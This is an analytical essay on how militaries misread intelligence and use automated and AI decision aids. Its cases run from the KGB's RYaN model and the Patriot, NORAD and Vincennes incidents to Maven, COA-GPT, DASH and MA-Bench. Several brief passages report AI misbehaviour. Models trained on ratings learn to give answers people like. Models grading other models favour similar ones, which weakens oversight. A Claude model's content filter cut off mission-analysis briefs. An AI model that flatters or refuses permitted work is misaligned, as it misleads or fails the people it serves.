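The KGB considered a score of 60 safe and 70 comfortable, while anything below 40 meant dangerous inferiority. By 1984 the score was 45. Because the score measured Soviet power relative to American power, it could fall even if the Soviet Union lost no missiles or factories. For example, if American power grew by a third, a score of 60 would fall to 45 (60 / 1.33).

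The score may have been roughly right about relative strength, since the Soviet economy was falling behind, but it could not measure American intentions. The United States was not preparing a first strike. KGB analysts treated a low score as a warning of war because they assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively superior, and no amount of economic data could correct that assumption.

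From 1981 KGB officers also looked for signs of war, alongside the model. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made detecting American war preparations the service's first priority and gave a new unit until November to tell its foreign stations what to look for. The unit asked for more time and did not get it, and some officers abroad thought the resulting instructions were badly conceived. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that the stations reported alarming details they did not themselves believe, because Moscow had asked for them, and that Moscow then took the reports as confirmation. This could happen without anyone lying, because a request for one kind of evidence will usually produce some.

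In Moscow, too, many senior KGB specialists on the United States had serious reservations about some of Andropov's views, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. But they shared his premise that a much stronger United States might strike, so their doubts did not extend to the model's logic.

The Board says that the model's effect on the Politburo is unclear, and it found no link between the score and any military plan. One passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors blacked out the start of the sentence, so the source of the claim is unknown. The Board could not see the Soviet leaders' deliberations, but it reasonably guessed that a numerical model appealed to them because nearly all had trained as engineers.

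During Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The Board believed that the fear behind such moves was genuine. The National Security Archive (2015) agreed, while acknowledging fierce disagreement among historians and policymakers. US intelligence analysts had dismissed the alarm as propaganda in their 1984 estimates. According to a CIA article on the episode, Soviet leaders wanted RYaN's data for strategic warning, so that they could strike new American missile sites first. But they also had reasons for alarm that did not come from a computer, including their calculation that the Pershing II missiles arriving in West Germany would cut their warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. RYaN probably reinforced an existing fear, and the public evidence does not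 support giving it a larger role.

### False missiles over Iraq

An air defence crew may have less than a minute to judge what its screen shows, whereas the Politburo had a month between reports. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot system, which tracks and shoots down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew, after its screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radar missile diving towards the battery. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

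In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) present the two incidents as cases of automation bias. Relying on an earlier paper by the engineer Mary Cummings, they write that the operators followed the system's classification although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. But the British inquiry into the Tornado incident found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and that the battery lacked the communications that would have given it a wider picture of the sky. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that automation bias requires contrary evidence within the operator's reach, and that an error caused by an unreasonable workload is not automation bias. By that definition the Tornado incident is a doubtful example, because the crew had a general reason to distrust the system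 but almost no way to check this particular warning.

The Army made the larger error in how it set the system up. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suits a war with heavy missile attacks, but in this one Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at targets Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The same rarity of real targets that fills a map with false launchers here put friendly pilots in danger.

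The task force also wrote that the system for telling friend from foe had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper repair. Exercise reports recorded the doubt, but that did not help a lieutenant who had a minute to decide.

### Checking the sensors at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. So did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Someone had let exercise data into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Within about six minutes, officers had contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that none of them had detected a missile.

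On 3 June 1980 the screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. The cause was a faulty chip, worth less than a dollar, in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to other headquarters. To test the line, the system routinely sent messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The totals changed in ways that didn't fit an attack, displays in different headquarters disagreed, and the sensors detected no missiles. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

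The officers could act on their scepticism because they had sensor data that reached them by a route the fault had not affected, a procedure that required them to check it, and a few minutes to do so. The Patriot crew had none of these in usable form. This explains the difference better than superior judgement at NORAD does. The NORAD episodes were still not harmless, since nuclear bombers were preparing to take off because of a defective chip.

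### USS Vincennes and disregarded data

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the case to show that rejecting a machine's output can be as harmful as trusting it. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

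According to the Navy's own investigation, Aegis did not label the aircraft an airliner, but its recordings show that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and sending a military code. The military signal had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport Flight 655 had just left, because an operator had not moved the area his equipment was interrogating. The display showed altitude only as a number, so the crew had to compare successive readings to see that the aircraft was climbing.

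One officer warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the warning. The captain had less than four minutes to decide after he first regarded the aircraft as a possible threat, and during that time others kept reporting an attacker. The investigators concluded that the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

It is debatable whether the crew distrusted Aegis. Nobody seems to have decided that it was unreliable, and they probably believed they were reading it correctly. But they acted against correct data from their own system, just as they might have if they had rejected it. A rule telling officers to put human judgement above the machine would not have saved Flight 655, because someone needed to check the altitude again.

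### What carries over to machine learning

In Vietnam and Moscow, a proxy, something countable that stands in for what the commander wants to know, gradually replaced the thing itself. Machine learning does not remove this problem, because a model trained on images labelled by analysts learns to reproduce the labels, including whatever the analysts tended to miss. In one respect it makes the problem worse, because a trained model can rely on a pattern that nobody chose and that nobody can identify from its millions of internal numbers. With the earlier systems, any officer could read the definition of a B for education and object that it left out Catholic schools, and KGB specialists had chosen RYaN's factors deliberately.

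AI models face almost the same central difficulty as RYaN. A model can learn to detect trucks because there are many pictures of trucks, but there is no set of past surprise nuclear attacks from which it could learn the warning signs. More computing power would have given the Politburo a more elaborate estimate of strength without improving its guess about intention.

People who report data also learn to slant it to improve a measure. This tendency is related to what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Replacing an adviser's opinion with satellite imagery and automated image detection removes the distortion caused by the adviser's wish to please a superior or win promotion, but similar distortion can return wherever people supply the data. Marine units now write their situation reports inside Maven, and if their commanders begin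 to judge them by what appears there, the units will have the same motive to slant reports that investigators looked for in the Vietnam advisers. Language models have a similar problem, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a model can learn from this to give answers that people like.

Numbers also lose their caveats as they move up the chain of command. Advisers could record their confidence on the HES worksheet, but the map had room for only one letter. Modern software can keep the caveats with the numbers, if the designers of each summary choose to show them.

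The faults at NORAD are the least useful guide to machine learning. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors now tend to be plausible but false, while obvious failures are less common. The false missile counts of 1980 could be recognised as errors because they changed erratically. A language model that summarises a mistaken report will normally produce a sensible paragraph, so an officer who relies on errors looking odd may notice them too late. Checking against separate sensors still works, provided that they do not share the error.

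Machine learning has one clear advantage over the older systems, which is that it is easier to test. Before a war, a tester can run a detector on thousands of stored images, change the weather or the terrain, and count its mistakes. Nobody could send a 1967 adviser back to the same hamlet on the same day to see whether he would give it the same grade. Testing helps only if someone acts on the results, and the Army failed to act on the fault in Patriot after repeated exercises had exposed it.

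## What is lost when one system replaces several groups of analysts?

Without a platform such as Maven, a commander might hear about the same enemy from an army intelligence section, an air force targeting cell, a national agency and an ally, each with its own files and methods. A single platform can merge their material into one assessment. The commander gets a fuller picture but may no longer see where those groups would have disagreed, and disagreement helps show how far to trust an estimate. If four groups count 200 enemy vehicles in a town and a fifth counts 600, the fifth may have counted decoys or found vehicles that the others missed, and the commander should find out which before sending troops.

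### The arithmetic of shared errors

Averaging several estimates removes error only to the extent that the errors differ. Suppose n groups estimate the number of vehicles. Each group's error has variance s², and the errors of any two groups have correlation r, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). To get the variance of the average, add the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to r × s², and divide by n²:

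[n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s²] / n² = s² × (r + (1 − r) / n).

With five groups, the variance is 0.2s² if the errors are independent and 0.84s² if r = 0.8. Adding more groups hardly helps in the correlated case, because the variance cannot fall below r × s². Two independent groups give a variance of 0.5s², which is lower than a hundred groups would give if their errors had a correlation of 0.8.

The table applies this to five groups that are each typically wrong by 100 vehicles. The commander can see the spread, which is the typical distance of the estimates from their own average. The variance of the estimates around that average is s² × (1 − r).

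| Correlation of errors | Variance of the average | Typical error of the average | Typical spread of the five estimates | Independent groups that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20s² | 45 vehicles | 100 vehicles | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.52s² | 72 vehicles | 77 vehicles | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.84s² | 92 vehicles | 45 vehicles | 1.2 |

As the correlation rises, the estimates move closer together but their average becomes less reliable. A commander who takes close agreement as a sign of accuracy will therefore be most confident in the average in the bottom row, where it is least reliable.

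On a shared platform, the threat map, the target list, the written summary, the forecast and a chatbot's answer may all draw on one data store. If a decoy or a missing report distorts the store, it can distort all five products, and a commander then learns little more from the five than from one. The value of 0.8 for r is only an illustration, since nobody appears to have published a measurement for Maven's products. Human groups have never reached an r of zero either, because they attend the same schools and read each other's reports.

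### The claim that 20 people replaced 2,000

The comparison between Maven's 20-person team and the 2,000 people of 2003 comes from Probasco, who wrote in August 2024 that the XVIII Airborne Corps could match the performance of the invasion's time-critical targeting cell. Her study was a joint project of CSET, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the corps, which helped document its own result by supplying data from the system and access to training.

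Probasco gives no footnote or method for the comparison and does not define "performance", which could mean speed, the number of targets or the quality of the choices. A fuller analysis may exist in private, since she considered details of the system unsuitable for publication. The task was targeting for artillery and other long-range fires, which the corps practised in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers found possible targets, filtered out unlawful ones, ranked the rest and assigned them to firing units. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live rounds against practice targets, so they could not test the cell against an enemy trying to deceive it or shoot back.

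Later accounts disagree on the details. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022 but cite only the 2024 paper, while CSIS places it in the 2023–24 exercises. Army Times wrote that 20 soldiers managed "the same workload", a stronger claim than the original. These publications all repeat one observation, so they are not separate confirmations of it.

The figure of 2,000 is also doubtful. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the air war, lists 1,966 staff in the entire air operations centre in Saudi Arabia on 21 March 2003. That is close enough to suggest that the 2,000 were the whole headquarters rather than one cell within it, although Probasco does not give her source. The air campaign flew 41,404 sorties in 30 days. Only 156 missions went against time-sensitive targets, meaning leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and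 another 686 went against other mobile or urgent targets, for a total of about 28 missions a day. The campaign also involved aerial refuelling, search and rescue, weather forecasting and about 1,200 airspace restrictions a day to keep aircraft and missiles apart. If the 2,000 people did all this, the reduction in staff for targeting alone must be much smaller than a hundredfold.

*Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes how members of the 2003 targeting cell, besides processing data, estimated the risk to civilians before a strike and then looked for ways to reduce it, such as choosing a different weapon. In an example from the U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, American soldiers came under attack while a B-1 bomber was flying home, and its crew worked with the cell to bomb the attackers.

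Some of the staff also slowed the operation by being cautious, and a comparison of speed would count that caution as a delay. British officers led certain shifts under stricter rules of engagement than the Americans. An American officer who studied the operation wrote that the British officers reconsidered risks before approving strikes, and that their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The sample is small, and the targets may have differed.

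It is unclear how much of this the smaller cell lost. Its soldiers still checked whether targets were lawful, and Probasco reports that operators switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling. The 2003 cell is also a questionable standard for comparison. Fifty of its 156 time-sensitive missions targeted Iraqi leaders, and Human Rights Watch found later that year that none of the 50 acknowledged strikes on leaders had killed the intended person. Another 102 targeted weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles of these weapons, though the category may have included missiles that did exist.

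### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which they believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research disagreed. Its analysts thought the evidence for a revived programme was inadequate and agreed with the Energy Department that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. They also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". After the invasion, American inspectors found no revived nuclear programme.

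INR's analysts had access to much of the same intelligence as the majority, but they answered to a different department and gave more weight to the Energy Department's engineers. The case suggests that separate judgement can reduce shared error even when groups share the same data. This benefit can easily disappear, as it did when the Energy Department rejected the centrifuge theory but still joined the majority in concluding that Iraq was rebuilding its programme.

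INR did not dissent from the main findings on chemical and biological weapons, which were also wrong. Much of the case for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose claims reached analysts in about 100 reports. Having another agency read those reports would not have added an independent source.

INR's dissent also failed to change policy. The estimate's editors printed its main objection among the key judgements but left its comment on African uranium in an annex. The public version mentioned only that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, without naming the departments that held this view. The Bush administration had other reasons for war, so a more prominent dissent might not have prevented it, but would have given members of Congress a better idea of how weak the nuclear evidence was.

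### Israel before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and allied groups broke through the barrier around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel had relied heavily on intercepted communications and on the barrier's cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns. Hamas used drones to disable cameras, communications towers and guns at the start of the attack, so several sources of warning failed together. The New York Times reported that Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, had also stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios the year before because it considered the work a waste of effort.

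The army nevertheless had warnings. More than a year earlier, Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan, which it code-named Jericho Wall, that closely resembled the eventual attack. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 reported that a Hamas exercise matched the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Soldiers who watched the border cameras, most of them young women, had also reported unusual training, and several later said their superiors had ignored them.

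After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, it set up a military intelligence unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. The unit is known informally as *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely". According to Israeli press reports, its head warned in the weeks before the October 2023 attack that Hamas might seek a confrontation, but the assessment did not change.

In February 2025 the Israeli army published summaries of its own inquiries, which found that it had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and had considered a large ground attack unrealistic. In November 2025 a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman judged several of the inquiries inadequate and concluded that the army had failed to give a warning despite having exceptionally good intelligence. These are the army's findings about itself, and they do not cover the government's policy towards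 Hamas.

The public findings do not list AI as a cause of the failure, but they show the effect of a belief that officers at many levels shared. The formula assumes that errors are as likely to be too high as too low. A shared belief biases every interpretation in the same direction, so averaging more reports does not remove the error. Israel had separate observers, a dissenting analyst and an official sceptic, so the case is also evidence that a commander needs more than additional opinions. Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were, and the public record does not show how many similar warnings had proved false.

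### Dependence on one vendor, and models that err alike

Training can build a common belief of this sort into language models. Maven relied on a single model, Anthropic's Claude, for its language functions. Claude was the first model of its class on the Pentagon's classified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, admitted in 2026 that "we were single-threaded on one vendor", according to CSIS. He added that he could not simply switch on other models, because connecting software to classified systems takes a lot of work.

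After the contract dispute with Anthropic showed that the Pentagon could lose its only model, Michael promised that this would not happen again. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, though CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would be available in Maven. GenAI.mil, a separate Pentagon portal, already offers tools from Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Defense One reported in September 2026. Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if it loses one, but it protects commanders from wrong answers only if the suppliers' models make different mistakes.

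Research suggests that different language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them.

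Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They also found that a model asked to grade answers tends to favour models that resemble it, which is a problem when one model is used to check another. Both studies used general tests and models that are now more than a year old, so neither measures how often current models would misread the same intelligence report. They are still a good reason not to assume that two models are independent just because different companies made them.

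### The case for fusion

Separate agencies have missed attacks because each held only part of the evidence. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had a US visa, and that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not put them on a watchlist until August 2001, and the FBI did not find them before they helped hijack an airliner on 11 September. The commission that investigated the attacks recommended a national centre to pool intelligence on terrorism. Having two separate agencies had not given the government a useful second opinion, because neither could assess evidence it had not seen.

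Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe units that are still reluctant to share records about their own forces. In one example, a planning tool finds two aircraft that can carry the missiles for a strike, but it cannot determine whether the pilots are qualified to use the missiles unless the squadron shares its records or someone calls to ask. Some data owners fear that outsiders will misread their data or overlook its limits. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider this fear reasonable, but they want the owners to help connect the data instead of withholding it.

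Separate databases can contain the same mistake, so checking one against another may not reveal it. In May 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which they had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that officials had checked the target against several databases and that none of them had the embassy's current address.

Fusion can therefore be useful even if it raises the correlation, provided it makes each product accurate enough. Five products with r = 0.8 match five independent groups only if their typical error falls to √(0.2 / 0.84), or about 49 per cent, of its previous level. This is plausible where each group previously saw only a fragment of the evidence, as in 2001. It is less likely where several groups already had most of the evidence and disagreed about its meaning, as they did over the aluminium tubes.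 These cases favour sharing the data widely while keeping more than one group to interpret it.

### Red teams, dissent channels and a second model

A red team is a group a commander assigns to attack a plan or an assumption, often by playing the enemy. In Millennium Challenge, a large US exercise in 2002, a red team under the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper sank much of the American fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers could set aside the weakness the red team had found. They refloated the ships and restricted what Van Riper could do next, and he stepped down in protest.

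Experiments give moderate support to the use of devil's advocates. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of laboratory studies found that people generally made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with expert advice alone. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that someone who sincerely holds a minority view prompts more original thinking than someone who is assigned to argue it. A person whose job is to object is also easy to discount, which may be part of what happened in Israel. A red team is more useful if it can see the original reports as well as the merged assessment, and if the commander has to answer its objections in writing.

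Dissent channels let people who disagree put their view on record. They are easy to run, and software can attach an objection to the disputed item instead of leaving it in an annex. But a channel does not create independent opinions. If every analyst starts from the same fused map, most will share its errors and have no objection to record. A headquarters can avoid this by having two groups write their estimates before they see each other's or the merged one. This takes time, so it suits deciding whether to open an offensive better than deciding whether to fire at a moving launcher.

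A faster check is to use a second model from another maker. Probasco reports that Maven's developers did something similar, giving several computer-vision companies the same task and comparing the results. Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 reports, and each is wrong on 50. If their errors are independent, the second model disagrees with the first on about 47 of the first model's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it disagrees on only 24 and repeats the other 26. It also makes 24 mistakes where the first model was right, so an officer has 48 disagreements to examine, half of which expose an error in the first model.

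Checking the 48 reports on which the two models disagree catches about half the errors, which is worthwhile provided that nobody treats agreement on the remaining 952 as proof that they are correct. The second model also cannot detect faults in data that both models use. Given the exercise data that caused NORAD's false alarm of 1979, it would probably have reported the same attack.

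## How do machines write military plans, and how good are the plans?

Software can write a military plan in three main ways. It can search a formal model of the forces for the arrangement with the highest score, learn from thousands of simulated battles which orders earn the most points, or use a large language model to draft a plan from a mission statement and some doctrine. Recent systems combine these methods. With every method, people decide beforehand what the software can take into account.

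### Search over a formal model

To use search, planners must describe in numbers where each unit is, how fast it moves, what its weapons can hit and how much each result is worth. The software then compares possible arrangements and returns the best one.

Suppose two aircraft have to attack a radar and a missile launcher. Aircraft A has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the radar and an 80 per cent chance of destroying the launcher. Aircraft B's chances are 80 and 30 per cent. A hurried planner might send A against the radar, its easier target, and B against the launcher, which gives 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 expected kills. Swapping the targets gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. With ten aircraft and ten targets, there are more than 3.6 million ways to assign one aircraft to each target, and software can find the best one far faster than a person can.

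The answer depends on the values someone entered. If the radar is worth v times as much as the launcher, the first pairing scores 0.9v + 0.3 and the second scores 0.8v + 0.8, so the first is better when v is above 5. A commander who sees only the winning pairing can't tell that it depends on v.

A formal model also leaves out any factor that nobody has entered. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes how simulations of large formations show each unit as a symbol on a grid, with a combat-power index based on its weapons and branch. Two battalions with the same tanks would then have the same index, even if one had not slept for three days. Supply figures act as limits in such models, so a wrong fuel entry can eliminate a plan before anyone sees it.

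### Reinforcement learning in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, a program plays a simulated battle many times, tries different orders and gradually favours those that earn more points. Developers must supply the simulator, the orders the program may issue and the scoring rule. A trained program can respond to events during the battle, but it produces each unit's next move instead of a written plan that the commander could read and amend.

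*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), by two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, used programs of this kind as a baseline. In the test battle, set in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, an armoured task force has to cross a river and seize an objective. The best of the earlier programs had needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn this one scenario.

The score added 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and deducted 10 for each friendly unit lost or retreating over a bridge. An attack that got five units across, destroyed six enemy units and lost eight of its own would score 50 + 60 − 80 = 30 points. An attack that got two units across, destroyed one enemy unit and lost none of its own would also score 30, though the difference would matter a great deal to a commander approving the plan. As Goecks and Waytowich describe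 it, the scoring rule also gave no points for holding the objective.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *IFPV* that programs that learn their behaviour can do badly when they face new weapons or a different deployment, and that retraining them takes many simulated battles. For example, a program that had learned to use four bridges might need retraining if the enemy destroyed one.

### Language models given a mission and doctrine

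Goecks and Waytowich built COA-GPT to avoid this training. It used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They gave the model the mission, the location of four bridges, the position of every unit on both sides, and short excerpts of doctrine on manoeuvres such as envelopment and frontal attack. Within seconds it returned a named plan with an order for every friendly unit, and a user could ask for changes in plain language.

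It could give each unit only one of two orders, which the unit kept for the whole battle: move to a point and fight whatever it met on the way, or attack one particular enemy unit. It could not order a unit to wait until another had crossed, or to withdraw if it came under heavy fire, even though the doctrine excerpts mentioned more complicated manoeuvres.

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. The text-only version, without human help, scored higher on average than all the earlier AI programs, and the best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other programs, and the expert lost the fewest. The researchers suggest that COA-GPT lost more because the others could issue new orders throughout the battle.

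Two features of the test made the software look better than it was. The enemy moved to fixed defensive positions and fired on whatever came into range, with one air unit on a set patrol. The human feedback also gave the model most of a plan. It consisted of two standard instructions, and the second was to send only the scout to one bridge and to split most of the other units into two groups to attack the enemy's artillery.

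Later work has tried to correct the physical mistakes of language models and to replace the passive enemy with one that responds. Huang and colleagues point out that general-purpose models handle weapon ranges, ammunition and geometry poorly, so they can write fluent plans that are physically impossible. Their system uses separate programs to find routes, assess the situation and coordinate the units, and a checker to reject actions that break hard limits. The system then tests the plan against a simulated opponent that predicts where the most important units will go and moves to stop them. In one simulator, the system improved mission success by 19.4 per cent over a language model that wrote the plan in a single step.

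The choice of opponent affects how good a plan looks. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, kept the friendly plans fixed in 50 artificial scenarios and varied only the enemy's reply. The friendly side won 92 per cent of the simulated battles against a single random reply, but 82 per cent when the enemy could pick the best of eight replies. The combat model was very simple, so the size of the drop means little, but any success rate from a simulator should be reported with a description of the enemy.

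Park and colleagues, from South Korea's defence ministry, its defence research agency and Inha University, propose a complete planning system but give no test results. In their design, a language model extracts the tasks from the higher headquarters' order, while other software maps the terrain and weather. A generative model trained on the enemy's doctrine then estimates the positions of enemy units that no sensor has found. The system produces several plans, simulates each against the enemy's most likely plan and recommends one, with its probability of success and expected losses.

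The proposed map shows observed enemy units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines, which would help a commander. But the simulation has to assign positions to the estimated units, so the calculated probability of success depends partly on guesses. Testing plans only against the most likely enemy plan is also narrower than the US Army's procedure, which includes the most dangerous one as well.

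The COA-GPT battle had 16 friendly units and 17 enemy units. Just choosing one enemy for each friendly unit to attack gives 17^16 combinations, or about 5 × 10^19. Software can examine only a small part of these, and its designers' rules determine which part. Park and colleagues' claim that current AI can generate "all possible" courses of action if it has the right data therefore cannot be literally true.

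### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The best-known comparison of planning software with people comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. In the second, DASH-2, held in Las Vegas in August 2025, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the Air Force's programme to connect its command systems, gave these figures in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software was therefore about 400 times faster per plan.

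The general added that some of the software's plans were not completely viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in certain weather. The official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both can be true, since people make mistakes too, but neither source gives the human error rate.

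The task in DASH-2 was also narrower than writing a full plan. The tools had to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified, much like the pairing of aircraft and targets described above. Developers had only two weeks to build them. According to Henley, 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single correction would have raised this above 90 per cent. This suggests that developers can repair such tools quickly, but a headquarters using the tool before the correction would have received three invalid recommendations in every ten.

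Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of the 300 would be invalid, and checking all 300 at a minute each would take five hours. In practice an officer will look at the few that the software ranks highest, and their order on the screen may affect which one he chooses.

DASH-3, held in September 2025, covered broader problems, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a drifting warship. Seven teams supplied tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the official results. The best tool's plans were 97 per cent viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent for plans made by people. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the software took less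 than a minute.

These figures compare the best machine with typical human performance. Even if all the tools were equally good, the top scorer would beat the average by luck. If seven tools each produced valid plans 80 per cent of the time, and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, the highest score would on average be about 90 per cent. That effect is too small to explain the difference between 97 and 48. But Henley doesn't give the typical tool's score or the best human team's score, which a buyer would also want.

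The organisers also deliberately put the human planners at a disadvantage, as Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most participants had trained for air operations but faced problems that also involved space, cyber and naval forces. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages of documents to absorb before the experiment, and the organisers then put them under time pressure to cause stress. Stress and unfamiliar problems are common in war, so the test was not unreasonable, but few of the participants had prepared for the task.

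The best tool's developers, by contrast, had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form the software could use, according to Ohlund. The tool's time of less than a minute doesn't appear to include this preparation, which someone would have to repeat whenever the forces or the situation changed.

Henley does not name the evaluators, define "viable" or say how many plans they scored. If they checked plans against the same spreadsheets that the tools had used, a plan based on wrong data could still pass. DASH-3 did not test whether developers had fixed the weather problem that appeared in DASH-2, because the simulation could not fully include weather. The organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

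DASH-3 is reasonable evidence that well-prepared software can beat inexperienced people at assembling a short tactical plan from the same data. It is much weaker evidence that software can write a division's plan for the coming week. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the results as about "80% solutions" and a good starting point.

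### How well language models read a situation

Before anyone proposes a plan, the staff does a mission analysis to work out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks, and what the commander still needs to find out. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this. Most of the team work for Scale AI, which has had a Pentagon contract for AI planning software.

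Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents. Each model read the documents and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another model then marked the briefs against requirements written by experts, 1,257 in all. In one scenario, a US force has to protect Cuban civilians, and its commander is also told to prepare plans for regime change but not to carry them out. A good brief has to state that the protection mission and the regime-change plans must stay separate, because otherwise hostile governments could present the protection force as an invasion.

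The best of 20 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, briefs met 58 per cent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when it had to infer a judgement that no document stated. Letting the models use more computation did not reliably help.

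About six in ten failures were outright omissions, and fewer than 2 per cent involved incorrect or unsupported content. In one brief, a model reduced a table naming seven partner governments to "willing regional partners". An officer would notice the gap only if he had read the documents himself. Each brief also contained three to five of the mistakes the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

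Models did best on constraints, where they got 72 per cent of the items, and worst on the information the commander would need before deciding, where they got 31 per cent. Their weakness on needed information is serious because a list of what he does not yet know is one of a commander's best protections against a confidently stated but mistaken plan. The content filter of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cut off every brief in one crisis and four out of five in another, so a headquarters that depended on the model would have had mostly fragments.

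Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs to compare with these, since a planning team needs a week or more to write one. It is therefore unknown whether a tired staff would score higher than 62 per cent. Four trained planners who marked a sample agreed only moderately, and the marking model matched their majority on 78 per cent of the items. The finding that models omit more than they invent is more secure than the exact scores.

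### Testing software that chooses its own steps

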